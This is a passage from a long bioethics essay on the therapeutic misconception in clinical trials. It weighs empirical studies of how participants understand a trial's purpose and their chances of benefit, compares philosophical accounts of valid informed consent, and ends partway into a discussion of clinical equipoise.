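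Patients may also have several purposes at once when they estimate their chances. A man who tells an investigator that he has an excellent chance may be stating a belief, reassuring his wife, or trying to improve his prospects by declaring his optimism in public. He may also have heard conflicting predictions and be repeating the one he likes best. This last possibility does little to support the case for measurement error, because someone who repeats the most hopeful prediction may well believe it.

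In *Expectations of benefit in early-phase clinical trials* (2008), Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues interviewed 45 people in cancer trials at two US medical centres to find out what they meant when they estimated their chance of benefit. They randomly assigned each person a frequency question, a belief question or a deliberately vague one, then discussed how the person had understood and answered it. The belief question drew higher estimates than the other two. When people justified their numbers, 60% mentioned the importance of a positive attitude. Among those who put their chances above 70%, 11 (85%) mentioned it, compared with 3 (27%) of those who answered below 50%.

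The numbers are small, but we would expect this pattern if the highest estimates were partly expressions of optimism. However, 51% of the participants also referred to their physical health. A person who says she will do well because she is fitter than most patients is giving a reason for her prediction, and she seems to mean it, even if she turns out to be wrong.

A larger experiment tested the effect of wording more directly. In *Research participants' high expectations of benefit in early-phase oncology trials* (2012), Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues questioned 171 people who had consented to a phase 1 or phase 2 trial but had not yet received the drug. According to the ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials*, they asked one group, "How confident are you that the experimental therapy will control your cancer", on a scale from 0% to 100%. They asked another group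 how many people out of 100 in the study would have their cancer controlled. The average answer was 64.4 to the confidence question and 43.1 to the frequency question.

The choice of question alone moved the average by 21 points among people in the same kinds of trial, with the same kinds of consent process. The two questions also seem to measure partly different things. People who were optimistic by nature or more spiritual tended to give higher answers to the confidence question, but these traits were not associated with answers to the frequency question. About a third of the confidence group answered exactly 50, perhaps to mean that it could go either way.

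Two results fit the argument less well. People who knew less about research gave higher answers to both questions, so some of the excess probably comes from poor understanding, though the associations were weak. A third group of 60 people answered the confidence question first, talked about their answer with the interviewer, and then answered the frequency question. Weinfurt and colleagues expected this to lower the final estimates, because people who exaggerate to express hope should have less need to do so once they have expressed it. But the average was 51.6, slightly higher than in the group that heard only the frequency question, although the difference could easily have been due to chance.

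Even 43 out of 100 is far above what the historical record suggests for such trials. "Control" is a looser word than "shrink", so some patients may have counted a tumour that merely stopped growing, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Better wording therefore removes part of the overestimate, but a good deal remains. The ASCO Post reports that the researchers called this remainder "therapeutic misestimation" and did not know how much of it came from trouble with numbers and how much from hope.

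In *Expert Point of View*, Weinfurt recommends telling patients how many people out of 100 have benefited in earlier trials, since nobody knows the chance for a particular patient. He recommends then checking their understanding with the same kind of question. He also suggests paying more attention to what patients do than to the odds they state. Someone who predicts a recovery but plans for every possible outcome probably understands the situation.

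*Comparison of Enrollees and Decliners of Parkinson Disease Sham Surgery Trials* reports a similar gap between hope and expectation among people with Parkinson's disease. Kim, Wilson and colleagues interviewed 61 people who had joined one of two sham surgery trials and 10 who had considered joining but declined. Each person rated possible reasons for taking part from 1, "not a reason", to 4, a strong reason. Those who enrolled gave "I hope it will help my PD" an average of 3.8 and "I expect it will help my PD" only 2.5. Yet when interviewers asked what chance of benefit they had expected, their median answer was 70%.

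Those who declined the trial gave a median estimate of 60%, which was not significantly different from the enrollees' 70%. If the 70% were a literal forecast that drew people into the trial, the decliners' estimate should have been much lower. With only 10 decliners, the study could have missed a real difference, but it did detect one in perceived risk, which the decliners put at 15% and the enrollees at 4%. The enrollees also said they would have joined with a 21% chance of benefit, so their inflated estimates may have had little effect on their decisions.

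Kim and colleagues conclude that wanting to benefit does not imply misunderstanding the study, just as people can buy a lottery ticket hoping to win while knowing that the lottery exists to raise money. As further evidence, they note that both groups rated the fact that the study was "not solely to benefit me directly" as no reason to decline. This evidence is weak because the rating shows only that the fact did not put people off when an interviewer presented it, not that they knew it when they made their decision.

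### Checking how people read the purpose question

The group tested the purpose question itself on people who were not in any trial. *Could the High Prevalence of Therapeutic Misconception Partly Be a Measurement Problem?* (2015) surveyed laypeople online, 100 in the first survey and 135 in a follow-up, using a short description of a phase 1 trial for ALS. The study checked whether respondents thought the question was about the purpose of the research or their own motives for joining.

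Only 2.5% of respondents who read the question as intended got it wrong, and 91.4% of those who got it wrong had not read it as intended. The respondents had no trial to join, so desperation or trust in their own doctor could hardly explain their errors. The survey is therefore good evidence that competent English speakers can misread the question. It is much weaker evidence about how well patients understand trials, because respondents mostly didn't face the pressures that might lead a patient to confuse research with treatment.

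In 2016 the group put the question to patients, surveying 72 people with ALS about a hypothetical study that would test an intervention in people for the first time. Ten of them, or 14%, said the study was mostly intended to help them. Asked how they had interpreted the question, seven of the ten said they thought it was about their own motives for participating. Only one of the 72 understood the question as intended and still gave the wrong answer.

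The survey's headline figure of 1.4% comes from that one person. It is not directly comparable with the online survey's 2.5%, because it is a share of all respondents, including any who misread the question, while the 2.5% is a share only of those who read it correctly. Two of the ten wrong answers also remain unexplained, since the people who gave them neither took the question to be about their motives nor understood it as intended.

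The ALS survey applied the same approach to estimates of benefit. Respondents estimated, on average, a 31% chance that their ALS would improve, and then explained what they had meant by their answers.

| What respondents said their estimate meant | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Hope, or the need for a positive attitude | 50% to 54% |
| "There is a lot of uncertainty" | 18.5% |
| "Those are the facts" | 12.6% |

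The hopeful answers came from 29 people, about 40% of the sample. Without them, the average would fall from 31% to roughly 17%. The clearest support for Weinfurt's account is that respondents who said they were stating facts averaged 12.6%, about a quarter of the average among those who said they were expressing hope. Still, 12.6% is optimistic for a disease that almost never improves and an intervention nobody has tried in people.

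Subtracting everyone who misread the purpose question could undercount the misconception, because the misreading could itself be a symptom of it. Someone who assumes that the trial exists for her benefit may see no difference between what it is for and why she is joining. Seven people answered a different question, so their answers were not evidence of the misconception, but they were not evidence that those people understood the purpose either. A researcher would have to explain the question and ask it again to find out. On the ALS survey's figures, the share who misunderstood the purpose could be anywhere from 1.4% to 14%, and perhaps higher, since some people who gave the right answer may also have been describing their motives. A person who wanted to contribute to science could say "to gain knowledge" without having thought about the researchers' aims.

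However, even the survey's 14% rate, which still includes the misreadings, is well below the rates that Appelbaum cites. Subtracting the misreadings therefore explains less than half of the gap between the two sides in this survey.

### Appelbaum's reply

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published the ALS survey in 2016 with a commentary by Appelbaum, *How not to test the prevalence of therapeutic misconception*. Appelbaum noted that dozens of studies had found the misconception, and described commonly accepted concepts as "prime targets for academic revisionism". He thought Kim's group had set out to challenge the idea that the misconception is a major concern. In his view, the ALS survey illustrated the problems with that effort, beginning with its premise that the apparent prevalence reflects measurement error.

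Kim and colleagues objected to the suggestion that they had a non-scientific motive. They agreed that the field treats the misconception as a given, but denied that the evidence supports this. They wrote that after decades of research the field still had no widely accepted definition, and that some definitions contained conceptual errors, such as treating a desire for benefit as a sign of misconception in itself. People can volunteer in the hope of getting better and still understand that helping them is not the study's main purpose.

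Appelbaum's side had already conceded part of this. Henderson and colleagues, including Lidz, wrote in 2007 that no consistent definition had emerged and that it was difficult to study prevalence meaningfully without one. Dozens of studies have counted different things, some with questions that respondents may misread, so together they do not establish a single well-confirmed rate. But not all of them rely on the purpose question, so showing that it is faulty would not discredit them all.

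### Hypothetical trials and well-informed patients

An obvious objection to the two surveys is that nobody in them was deciding whether to join a real trial. A person reading a description has no recruiter to trust and no hopes that depend on the answer. An ALS patient filling in a survey may find it easy to say that a study is for science, but harder to remember this when a neurologist offers her a place in one.

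Appelbaum's side cannot reject hypothetical trials altogether, because it has used them too. *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, which he coauthored, used hypothetical trials to test a new way of explaining research. They are more reliable for that purpose than for estimating prevalence, because two groups can be compared fairly as long as both face the same imaginary situation, while an estimate of prevalence has to carry over to real decisions. But the San Diego schizophrenia study, which he also coauthored, measured mistaken beliefs with a hypothetical trial and found many of them, so people can make the mistake even when the trial is imaginary.

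The group also interviewed 90 people with advanced Parkinson's disease who had enrolled or intended to enrol in real sham surgery trials. Five of them (5.6%) answered the purpose question incorrectly, but all five showed an excellent understanding of the procedures. In the whole sample, 60% were motivated mainly by personal benefit, and 44% had their own doctor as the investigator at their site. Neither factor was generally associated with more signs of misconception, and the people who mainly wanted to benefit were more sensitive to the risks. A 2021 phase 1 study that used the group's method found that 12% of patients were definitely mistaken, a higher rate than in the ALS survey.

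The results also depend on who takes part. Kim's group recruited the ALS patients through academic and patient organisations, whose members may know more about research than most patients do. In a footnote to his reply, Appelbaum gave data from a study that Lidz was then leading, which used a scale where higher scores meant less misconception. The 36 people from a list of volunteers interested in research averaged 38.1, and the 55 people newly recruited from a clinic averaged 30.4. Kim's patients may not have resembled the volunteers, and the volunteers and clinic recruits probably differed in other ways, but the result is a good reason not to apply a rate of 1.4% to patients in general. Education is another reason for caution. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* reported less misconception among people with more education, and 57% of the enrollees in the comparison with decliners had at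 least a college degree.

Sham surgery trials are also an unusual setting for studying whether people mistake research for treatment, because no doctor would drill into a patient's skull and implant nothing as a form of care. Anyone who understands the sham procedure has a strong clue that the trial is research. The timing of some interviews may also have helped enrollees recognize this. Kim and colleagues interviewed all their enrollees after surgery, and the sponsor of one trial had them wait until participants could know which group they had been in. Nearly half of the enrollees from that trial were interviewed more than four years after surgery. Appelbaum's group interviewed most people on the day they consented, which is a better test of what they believed when they signed.

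### What the purpose question leaves out

The purpose question cannot detect the error that Appelbaum's group found in its first interviews. The woman in the borderline personality trial could have answered it correctly and still been wrong about how the researchers would choose her medication. In his reply to Kim's group, Appelbaum described the misconception as inaccurate beliefs about how far treatment is individualised and how likely it is to help. A survey could show that everyone understands a trial's purpose without testing for the first of these beliefs.

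Unlike her, the five people in the Parkinson's interviews understood the procedures but apparently not the purpose. They would count as mistaken under Henderson and colleagues' definition if they meant what they said, but probably not under Grisso's rules for individualised care. Kim's group has the more natural explanation, which is that they were describing their own hopes. It is hard to see how people could know that chance will decide whether surgeons implant anything and still think the study is mostly for their benefit.

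*Faith, Hope And (No) Clarity* (2016), another commentary on the ALS survey, shows how easily a mistake about a trial's purpose can be confused with a mistake about its methodology. It quotes an older statement by Appelbaum that participants misjudge risks and benefits because they fail to understand "the underlying scientific methodology", but then treats a mistake about purpose as central to the misconception. Kim's method is a good test for a mistake about purpose, but testing for a mistake about methodology requires questions about doses, placebos and who decides on them.

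Such questions are less open to the pragmatic objection, though it can still apply. "I hope it isn't by chance", for example, could express hope. But the woman who thought that the researchers would give placebos only to people who might not need medication was explaining how she believed the trial worked, which is hard to read as optimism or a statement of her motives. The San Diego researchers also asked people to explain their answers, a small version of the check that Kim's group recommends, and the explanations supported taking the wrong answers at face value.

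## The case that consent can be valid despite the mistake

Better survey questions would probably reduce the number of participants who seem to mistake research for treatment, but some would remain. Appelbaum thinks those people have not validly consented. Several philosophers and bioethicists agree that these participants are mistaken but think many of them have still validly consented.

People who argue that consent can be valid despite the mistake reject what Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, call the "standard view", on which valid consent requires participants to understand everything that investigators must disclose. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, describes two problems with this view. Participants regularly fail to understand basic facts, so if valid consent requires them to, malpractice is widespread. And if no workable reform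 would make everyone understand, insisting on understanding would stop valuable research.

Hardly anyone acts as though the standard view were true. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of US cancer patients in trials, in which 29% thought researchers had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer and another 40% were unsure. Anyone who believed these patients' consent was invalid should have called for such trials to stop, but the reaction was muted.

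In another study, Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel of experts to agree on what people must understand before joining a biobank, a store of samples and data for research. A third of potential participants still missed at least one item after reviewing the information and retaking the test. For several items, more than 30% of the panel were then unwilling to exclude people who had missed them. Bioethics Today's *Informed Consent* quotes Beskow and Weinfurt's suggestion that understanding might be better viewed as an "ethical aspiration" than as a requirement.

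These reactions are weak evidence about whether consent is valid, because biobank research carries little risk and researchers have an interest in a standard that lets their studies continue. The critics still need to explain why a mistaken participant's permission should count.

### Understanding as an aspiration

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argued in *The Lancet* in 2003 that informed consent consists of two separate duties, to disclose information and to obtain voluntary agreement, which people have wrongly treated as one. In his view, investigators explain a trial in the hope that participants will understand it, but participants can validly consent even if they don't. Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, says that requiring understanding confuses an aspiration with a "minimum ethical standard". He also objects that the standard view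 makes investigators wholly responsible for whether participants understand.

If understanding is optional, something else has to protect participants. *Understanding, interests and informed consent* (Bromwich, 2014) describes Sreenivasan's answer. One good reason to want participants to understand a trial is so they can look after their own interests, but some trials are already in their interests. He means trials that are past phase 1, comply with the regulations, have passed ethics review and would be worth the risk for the direct benefit to the participant alone. He thinks a competent adult who voluntarily joins such a trial after hearing the relevant information gives "perfectly valid" consent, even if she has the risks and benefits wrong.

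Bromwich argues that no trial is both as good for participants as ordinary care and open to therapeutic misconception. Even a trial of two standard drugs usually adds research-only tests that carry some risk, so joining is slightly worse for participants than ordinary care. A few studies need no extra procedures because researchers can answer the study question from ordinary clinical outcomes. But Bromwich thinks people in those studies are right to believe that their care is directed at their wellbeing, so they have no misconception.

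Both parts of this argument go a bit too far. The first assumes that ordinary care is always the right comparison. Jansen (2022), in *Two Models of Informed Consent*, points out that the right baseline is sometimes no treatment, and that even a very risky procedure with a small chance of helping can look favourable by comparison. The second doesn't account for mistakes about method. If chance decides which of two standard drugs each participant gets, someone who believes her doctor chose hers is mistaken, however good her care is. So there are probably some trials of the kind Sreenivasan describes, but there may not be many, and he leaves out phase 1 trials, where the misconception is especially worrying.

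Bromwich has a better objection to his more radical claim that, in a favourable trial, we should treat agreement out of ignorance the same way as refusal out of ignorance. Someone who refuses a procedure out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has touched her. If she agrees out of ignorance and her agreement doesn't count, the procedure violates her rights. Similarly, a surgeon who removes a diseased appendix without asking a patient who could have answered wrongs her, even though the operation serves her interests. So the fact that a trial is good for a participant can't by itself show that she consented to it.

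### Fair dealing

Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, also give weight to participants' interests, but they consider the conduct of the person seeking consent as well. They reject the usual model, on which consent is valid only if it is an autonomous authorisation and so rests on substantial understanding. They argue that this model keeps people out of trials that would probably suit them and doesn't give investigators fair notice of when they can rely on someone's consent. On their "fair transaction" model, consent is valid when investigators treat people fairly while those people make decisions that fit their own preferences and values.

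PRIM&R's *From the Director: Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, an essay by the head of a US research ethics organisation, retells Miller and Wertheimer's two main examples. In the first, a trial randomly assigns people with depression to one of two standard treatments with similar expected risks and benefits. The investigators explain this clearly, but some participants still think the doctor will choose whichever treatment is best for them. Miller and Wertheimer consider their consent valid because they chose freely after a proper explanation and can expect to do about as well as in ordinary care, and because turning them away would be disrespectful.

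The second trial compares an experimental antidepressant with a placebo. Miller and Wertheimer think the misconception does invalidate consent in this case, because participants who have it do not realize that they might go without active treatment.

Even if the investigators explained both trials equally clearly, the verdicts would still differ because of what participants stand to lose. Miller and Wertheimer can reply that fairness requires investigators to do more when the stakes are higher, including more to promote and test comprehension. But if a participant in the placebo trial remained mistaken after that effort, they would presumably have to say either that her consent was now valid or that understanding matters in its own right when the stakes are high.

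PRIM&R's director objects that risk should not decide how much we care whether people know they are in research. She or he allows that the consent process for a low-risk study can be simpler, but argues that respect requires us to care every time. This is a good reason to explain research properly in every trial, but it doesn't show that consent is invalid whenever a participant misunderstands a good explanation. Defenders of the older model think it is invalid, because "informed consent" simply means autonomous authorisation, as Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent* puts it. Miller and Wertheimer would deny that the meaning of the phrase can determine which permissions an investigator may act on.

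### What the participant has to grasp

Millum and Bromwich try to separate disclosure from understanding with an example that doesn't rely on the trial being good for the participant. They imagine a drug with risks A, B, C and D. In one case, the investigator knows only about A and B, through no fault of her own. She discloses both and adds that there may be unknown risks. The participant understands and agrees, and his consent seems valid. In the other case, she also knows about C but doesn't disclose it. The participant hears and understands the same things, but his consent now seems invalid.

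Millum and Bromwich attribute the difference to what the investigator did, since what the participant understands can't explain it. They argue that she controlled his decision by withholding C. To avoid this, investigators must disclose any information that they know, have reason to think is relevant to the decision, and judge that the participant would reasonably expect to hear. They must also present it in a form the participant can follow, because explaining the risks in English to someone who speaks only Spanish is another way of withholding them.

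The participant needs to understand much less. He has to know that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is permitting. If a doctor asks to draw a man's blood and the man mishears it as a question about the traffic, he hasn't consented by saying yes. But he could validly consent to the blood draw without knowing its risks or what the doctor wants the blood for. Millum and Bromwich hold that valid consent requires understanding all three things and can require no further understanding, and they conclude that the number of research participants whose consent is invalid "may be quite small".

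### Agreeing to a different project

An opponent can accept the three items and say that people with the misconception fail the last one, because they don't know what they are permitting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to what someone else will do to them "under a certain description". If the purpose is part of that description, then Mark, the retired engineer who thought Horng and Grady's toxicity study was an attempt to shrink his tumour, agreed to something nobody had offered him and did not consent to the actual study.

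Millum and Bromwich reply that every act has countless true descriptions and that nobody could grasp them all. We need consent because it permits an act that would otherwise violate someone's rights, so the person has to understand how it changes what others may do to them. Mark knows that doctors will give him a toxic new drug, which would violate his rights over his body if he hadn't agreed. He doesn't need to know why they want to give it to him, just as you can lend someone your car for an hour without knowing where they plan to go.

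The car example is weaker than it looks, because the lender has no particular belief about the trip, whereas Mark agreed in large part because of a false belief. But suppose you lend a neighbour the car because you mistakenly think she is visiting her mother in hospital. She is going shopping, and she never mentioned a hospital. It would be odd to say that she took the car without your permission. A false belief about someone's purpose can evidently leave consent intact, at least when the other person did nothing to cause it.

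Appelbaum's side has a stronger answer, which uses Millum and Bromwich's own test. They say that a participant must understand exactly how her consent redraws the boundaries, and the rights they discuss protect a person's body and property. But Appelbaum treats consent to a trial as also releasing a doctor from the duty to act only for the patient. If patients have a claim to that loyalty, joining a trial redraws this boundary too, and a participant who doesn't realise this has not understood what she is permitting. The objection would then succeed without a general rule that people must know the purpose of what they agree to.

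The two sides may disagree less about consent than about what an investigator owes a participant to begin with. A patient whose own cardiologist invites her to join a trial plausibly has a claim to that doctor's undivided loyalty, while someone who volunteers at a research unit where she has never been a patient has no obvious claim to the staff's.

Another of Millum and Bromwich's examples slightly supports the objector. They say that permission to "draw blood" in a clinic covers a small amount from the arm but not two pints, because context fixes what people have agreed to. Context also affects the meaning of "I'd like to start you on this drug," which in a clinic normally implies that the doctor picked the drug for this patient. A participant who thinks she is receiving treatment may understand the words that way even if the investigator doesn't intend it.

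### Trust in the wrong thing

In *Beyond informed consent*, De Melo-Martín and Ho (2008) think the debate over understanding, though important, may be too narrow. They argue that the misconception also matters because participants can misplace their trust and others can exploit that trust.

Most consent depends heavily on trust. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* points out that participants usually lack the expertise to judge a study and agree because they trust the researcher who presents it. Researchers invite that trust when they assure and advise people. This trust is not a defect in itself, since patients trust surgeons in the same way, and few could follow an operation step by step.

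Whether participants' trust is well placed depends on what they trust researchers to do. In *All you Need is Trust?*, a study of genomic research in the Colombo district of Sri Lanka, some people said they had consented knowing that they did not fully understand. Others had clear but false ideas about how they would benefit. The first group knew they were relying on the researchers' judgement, and honest and competent researchers could deserve that trust. The second group were relying on the researchers for benefits they had never undertaken to provide. The Cambodian malaria study, *Community perceptions, trust, and experiences of malaria clinical research and participation*, found this second kind of reliance among participants who trusted the research clinic because they mistook its research procedures for care.

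Trust is a poor substitute for understanding because people can't trust well without a rough idea of what the other person is trying to do, and someone with the misconception is wrong about exactly that. But de Melo-Martín and Ho present trust as a further concern, not as a new test of validity. Considering trust in this way can reveal a wrong that the other accounts can miss, since an investigator who takes advantage of a patient's faith in doctors seems to do something wrong even if the resulting consent is valid.

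### One participant, three versions

To compare these positions, suppose that Anna joins Miller and Wertheimer's trial of two standard depression drugs. She knows that she will take one of the two, that they have certain side effects, which she understands, and that she can say no. But she believes that the investigator will choose the drug that suits her, when a computer will assign one at random.

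In the first version, the investigator explains everything clearly and doesn't know that Anna is mistaken. In the second, the explanation is just as clear, but Anna says on her way out that she is glad someone will be picking the right drug for her, and the investigator says nothing. In the third, the investigator causes the error by telling her, "We'll find the one that works for you." None of these authors discusses Anna, but their positions seem to imply the following verdicts.

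| Position | Unaware of the error | Aware and silent | Caused the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Invalid, but the investigator is blameless | Invalid | Invalid |
| Sreenivasan | Valid if the trial is favourable to her | Probably valid on the same condition | Invalid, because disclosure failed |
| Miller and Wertheimer | Valid | Unclear | Probably invalid |
| Millum and Bromwich | Valid | Probably invalid if the truth could have changed her mind | Invalid if the truth could have changed her mind |
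| De Melo-Martín and Ho | Misplaced trust | Exploited trust | Trust that the investigator misdirected |

The sharpest disagreement about validity is in the first column, but it makes little difference to what the investigator should have done. Millum and Bromwich point out that a doctor with no reason to suspect a misunderstanding may be innocently mistaken about whether she has valid consent, and may be permitted to go ahead. A defender of the standard view can say the same about Anna's investigator.

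The disagreement matters more for research as a whole. Investigators know from decades of studies that some participants will not grasp randomisation, even if they can't tell which ones. Millum and Bromwich accept that researchers who keep using explanations they know don't work, when better ones are available, risk the kind of control that invalidates consent. An investigator who has read this literature is therefore somewhere between the first version and the second.

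The second version is the hardest for anyone who thinks consent is valid as long as the participant had a fair opportunity to learn about the trial. Jansen describes a participant who is willing to join a trial and has had every chance to find out about it, but doesn't want to know. Jansen argues that if a researcher who knows this should not enrol her, the autonomous authorisation model can easily explain why, but the fair opportunity view has trouble explaining it because she did have the chance to learn.

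Anna had hers too, but her case is easier in one respect. Jansen's participant has turned information down, and respect for that choice is at least some reason to let her join as she is. Anna has made no such choice, because she doesn't know that she is mistaken, and the investigator could correct her in one sentence. Miller and Wertheimer could reasonably call the investigator's silence unfair dealing. They also say that investigators should in general be "reasonably confident" that participants understand, and this investigator knows that Anna does not. However, they accept less understanding when a trial is low-risk, and they would have to explain why a mistake that leaves consent valid in the first version invalidates it once someone overhears it.

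On Millum and Bromwich's account, Anna's remark changes the investigator's control over the decision. Before the remark, the investigator had done all she could to inform Anna. Afterwards, she withholds a relevant fact that Anna plainly lacks and would expect to hear. Whether this invalidates Anna's consent depends on whether the fact could have changed her mind.

The investigator's duty to speak up doesn't depend on whether Anna's consent is valid. Paul Christopher, a psychiatrist at Brown University who led the *Reducing therapeutic misconception* study, said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Ignoring misconceptions of clinical research vs. clinical care ‘devalues participants’ dignity’* (2017) that researchers who become aware of participants' misunderstandings "have a duty to try to correct them".

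There is nearly complete agreement that consent is invalid in the third version. Even Sreenivasan, who asks least of the participant, requires proper disclosure, and a misleading promise doesn't meet that requirement. Millum and Bromwich say that a researcher who hides a risk to spare someone worry can invalidate consent just as a dishonest one can.

An investigator who believes what she tells participants is more of a problem for Millum and Bromwich. Attendees at the MRCT Center's June 2025 meeting acknowledged that researchers often have the therapeutic misconception themselves. Millum and Bromwich hold that nobody can control a decision by withholding information they don't have. If a researcher is negligently ignorant of well-known risks, they say, she has failed in her professional duty but the consent is still valid. An investigator would almost certainly know that her own trial is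 randomised, but she might sincerely think that it exists to help the people in it, and tell them so. On this account, a participant who believed her could still have validly consented. This is hard to accept, because the participant's position is the same whether or not the investigator was sincere.

The verdicts also depend on the stakes. If one of Anna's two drugs were a placebo, Miller and Wertheimer would call her consent invalid even in the first version, and Sreenivasan's argument would no longer apply if the trial stopped serving her interests. Millum and Bromwich would not change their verdict on validity, provided that she knew she might get a placebo, but they would add a duty of care. Their example is Billy, who signs up for a phase 1 trial of a brain implant for epilepsy after staring out of the window, barely skimming the form and asking no questions. He may understand enough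 to permit the surgery, but they think it may still be wrong to enrol him, because people have an interest in making good decisions, and investigators should do more to secure that interest when a bad decision could do more harm.

### Void, or only worse

At the 2025 meeting, someone asked whether the misconception invalidates consent or only lowers its quality. The speaker replied that it depends on the study. The misconception comes in degrees, and trials with different methods and risks call for different thresholds. Researchers should decide before recruitment what participants in their trial have to understand, test them on it after they consent, and teach them again if necessary.

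This advice is sensible and suits Miller and Wertheimer's pair of depression trials, but it leaves open what to do about a participant who fails the test a second time. The speaker preferred better education to excluding groups who tend to score badly, but researchers will eventually have to decide whether to exclude some individuals.

A second speaker put less weight on consent, describing it as an imperfect process and a ritual that expresses a commitment to values such as free choice. On this view, the main ethical obligation is to protect participants, and giving a placebo to someone with a life-threatening condition when an effective treatment exists would be wrong whatever the person had signed or understood. The speaker also told a story about a surgical resident who tried to get consent from an unconscious patient by putting a pen in the patient's hand and signing, though the patient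 was evidently unable to take part in the ritual.

US regulations do not explicitly require comprehension, so an investigator could comply with them in the first and second versions of Anna's case. The principles behind the regulations are more demanding. The Belmont Report, the 1978 statement of US research ethics, makes investigators responsible for finding out whether participants have understood. The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, directs doctors to seek consent only after ensuring that the person has understood the information.

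The 2018 revision of the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, falls in between. It requires the consent process to begin with a short presentation of the information most likely to help people understand why they might or might not want to join. This provision doesn't require anyone to check whether people understood. Millum and Bromwich welcome the change, which fits their view that investigators owe people a fair chance to understand.

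Participants may disagree. One person at the meeting described a patient who joined a study hoping for a higher dose of a medication and felt deceived on learning about randomisation. If the study was explained well at the start, the investigator was not at fault under most of the accounts above, but the patient still lost trust in research.

### Whose choice is it?

Some critics are more concerned about the concept's effect on patients than about research being halted. In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, Pearce (2026) argues that delays from ethics review cause far more deaths than they prevent, particularly among terminally ill people. Pearce, who works at an engineering centre at Western University in Ontario, proposes tiered consent based on disease severity and a role for patients in governing trials, among other reforms. In a commentary, Min-Fu Tsan objected that the whole framework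 rested on a therapeutic misconception.

Pearce replied in July 2026 in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, where he calls this use of the concept "paternalism dressed as ethics". He says that the misconception is an error participants make, and that he is not a participant. He claims that a dying person can reasonably prefer some chance of getting a drug to no chance, and that a competent adult is the right person to weigh that chance. He does not claim that trials are treatment or that everyone who enrols gets the drug.

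Pearce is right on this point. A patient who reasons this way understands the purpose, the method and the odds, like Thomas, the painter in Horng and Grady's trial. Calling the preference itself a misconception would misuse the term.

Pearce goes further, arguing that an ethics board infringes a patient's autonomy when it treats their view of a trial as a mistake in need of correction. This conflates correcting people with excluding them. Telling Mark that his trial is looking for a tolerable dose takes no option away from him, and he might well join anyway. Barring him if he still wants to join after hearing this would be paternalistic, and that is the case Pearce should worry about. *Presuming patient autonomy in the face of therapeutic misconception* proposes a reasonable safeguard, which is to presume that patients are autonomous unless there is compelling evidence of serious misunderstanding.

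Two of his supporting arguments don't work. He says the US Right to Try Act would be incoherent if seeing a trial as therapy were always a misconception. But that law lets dying patients seek unapproved drugs outside trials, where there may be no research to confuse with treatment. He also cites de Melo-Martín and Ho as showing that people overextend the doctrine when they use it to override autonomy. Their abstract instead adds misplaced and exploited trust to the reasons for taking the misconception seriously. Dying patients with no other options seem especially exposed to both.

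The philosophers who relax the understanding requirement also give Pearce little help. Miller and Wertheimer relax it for trials that offer a favourable balance of risks and benefits. Millum and Bromwich think the obligation to make sure people understand becomes much more stringent in a first-in-human study. Jansen's point about baselines supports the opposite conclusion, because even a small chance of benefit can be worth taking for someone with no treatment left. But this is a reason to let such patients enrol, not to leave them misinformed.

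Much of Pearce's complaint is about time. He cites a large multi-site study in which the median wait from the first planning call to approval by a central ethics committee was 216 days. By comparison, explaining a trial's purpose to a patient and checking that she understands it might add an hour.

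## The case that research and care are not so separate

Some trials offer treatment about as good as a clinic's, and some doctors run trials partly to help the people in them. A participant who expects good care from such a trial may be right, though most arguments about consent assume that a participant who sees a trial as care is mistaken.

### Clinical equipoise

A doctor who knows that one treatment is better has to offer it. This seems to rule out randomisation as soon as she has a preference, because some of her patients would then get the treatment she considers second best. In 1974 Charles Fried used the word "equipoise" for the uncertainty that would avoid this problem. *Rehabilitating Equipoise* (2003) explains that, on Fried's version, a doctor may offer a trial only if she is genuinely uncertain which treatment is preferable.

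In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the ethicist Benjamin Freedman thought that hardly any trial could meet the condition that its doctors have no preference between the treatments. Investigators usually start a trial because they have some reason to think the new treatment will work. Even a doctor who begins with no preference could form one after the first pair of results, which counts as much towards the final statistics as the last pair. Others had suggested that an independent committee could keep the interim results from the investigators. Freedman replied that a doctor who agrees not to look is like one who fails to call the laboratory for a patient's test results.

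Benjamin Freedman proposed looking for uncertainty in the profession instead of in the individual doctor. "Clinical equipoise" exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or soon would if the treatment is new. A trial must begin in that state, and its design must be reasonably likely to settle the disagreement. An investigator who strongly prefers treatment B, and would even want it for her own family, can still ethically randomise patients between A and B if she recognises that competent colleagues prefer A.

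Freedman gives colleagues so much weight because medicine depends on shared, tested knowledge. A medical licence certifies that a doctor has acquired this knowledge, not that she guesses well. He also points out that while experts disagree, it is largely a matter of chance whether a patient sees a doctor who prefers treatment A or one who prefers B. A patient in an ordinary clinic may feel that her doctor has picked the right drug for her, when an equally good doctor would have picked the other. In a randomised trial, her treatment depends on chance assignment instead of on which doctor she happens to see.

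London and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* that each arm of a trial in equipoise is broadly consistent with competent medical care, so a patient can join without worrying about being worse off. If they are right, a participant in such a trial who believes she is getting good treatment is not mistaken about that.

However, an individual patient may clearly prefer one treatment even when experts are divided over which is better for patients as a group. *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* gives the example of a trial comparing lumpectomy with mastectomy for breast cancer, where many women may prefer lumpectomy because it is less disfiguring. Freedman relies on disclosure to deal with preferences. An investigator who clearly prefers one treatment may have to tell patients, who can decline the trial if they trust her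 judgement over the profession's. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* adds a "clinical judgment principle", which restricts the patients a doctor may invite to join a trial, even an approved one.

### Miller and Brody's reply

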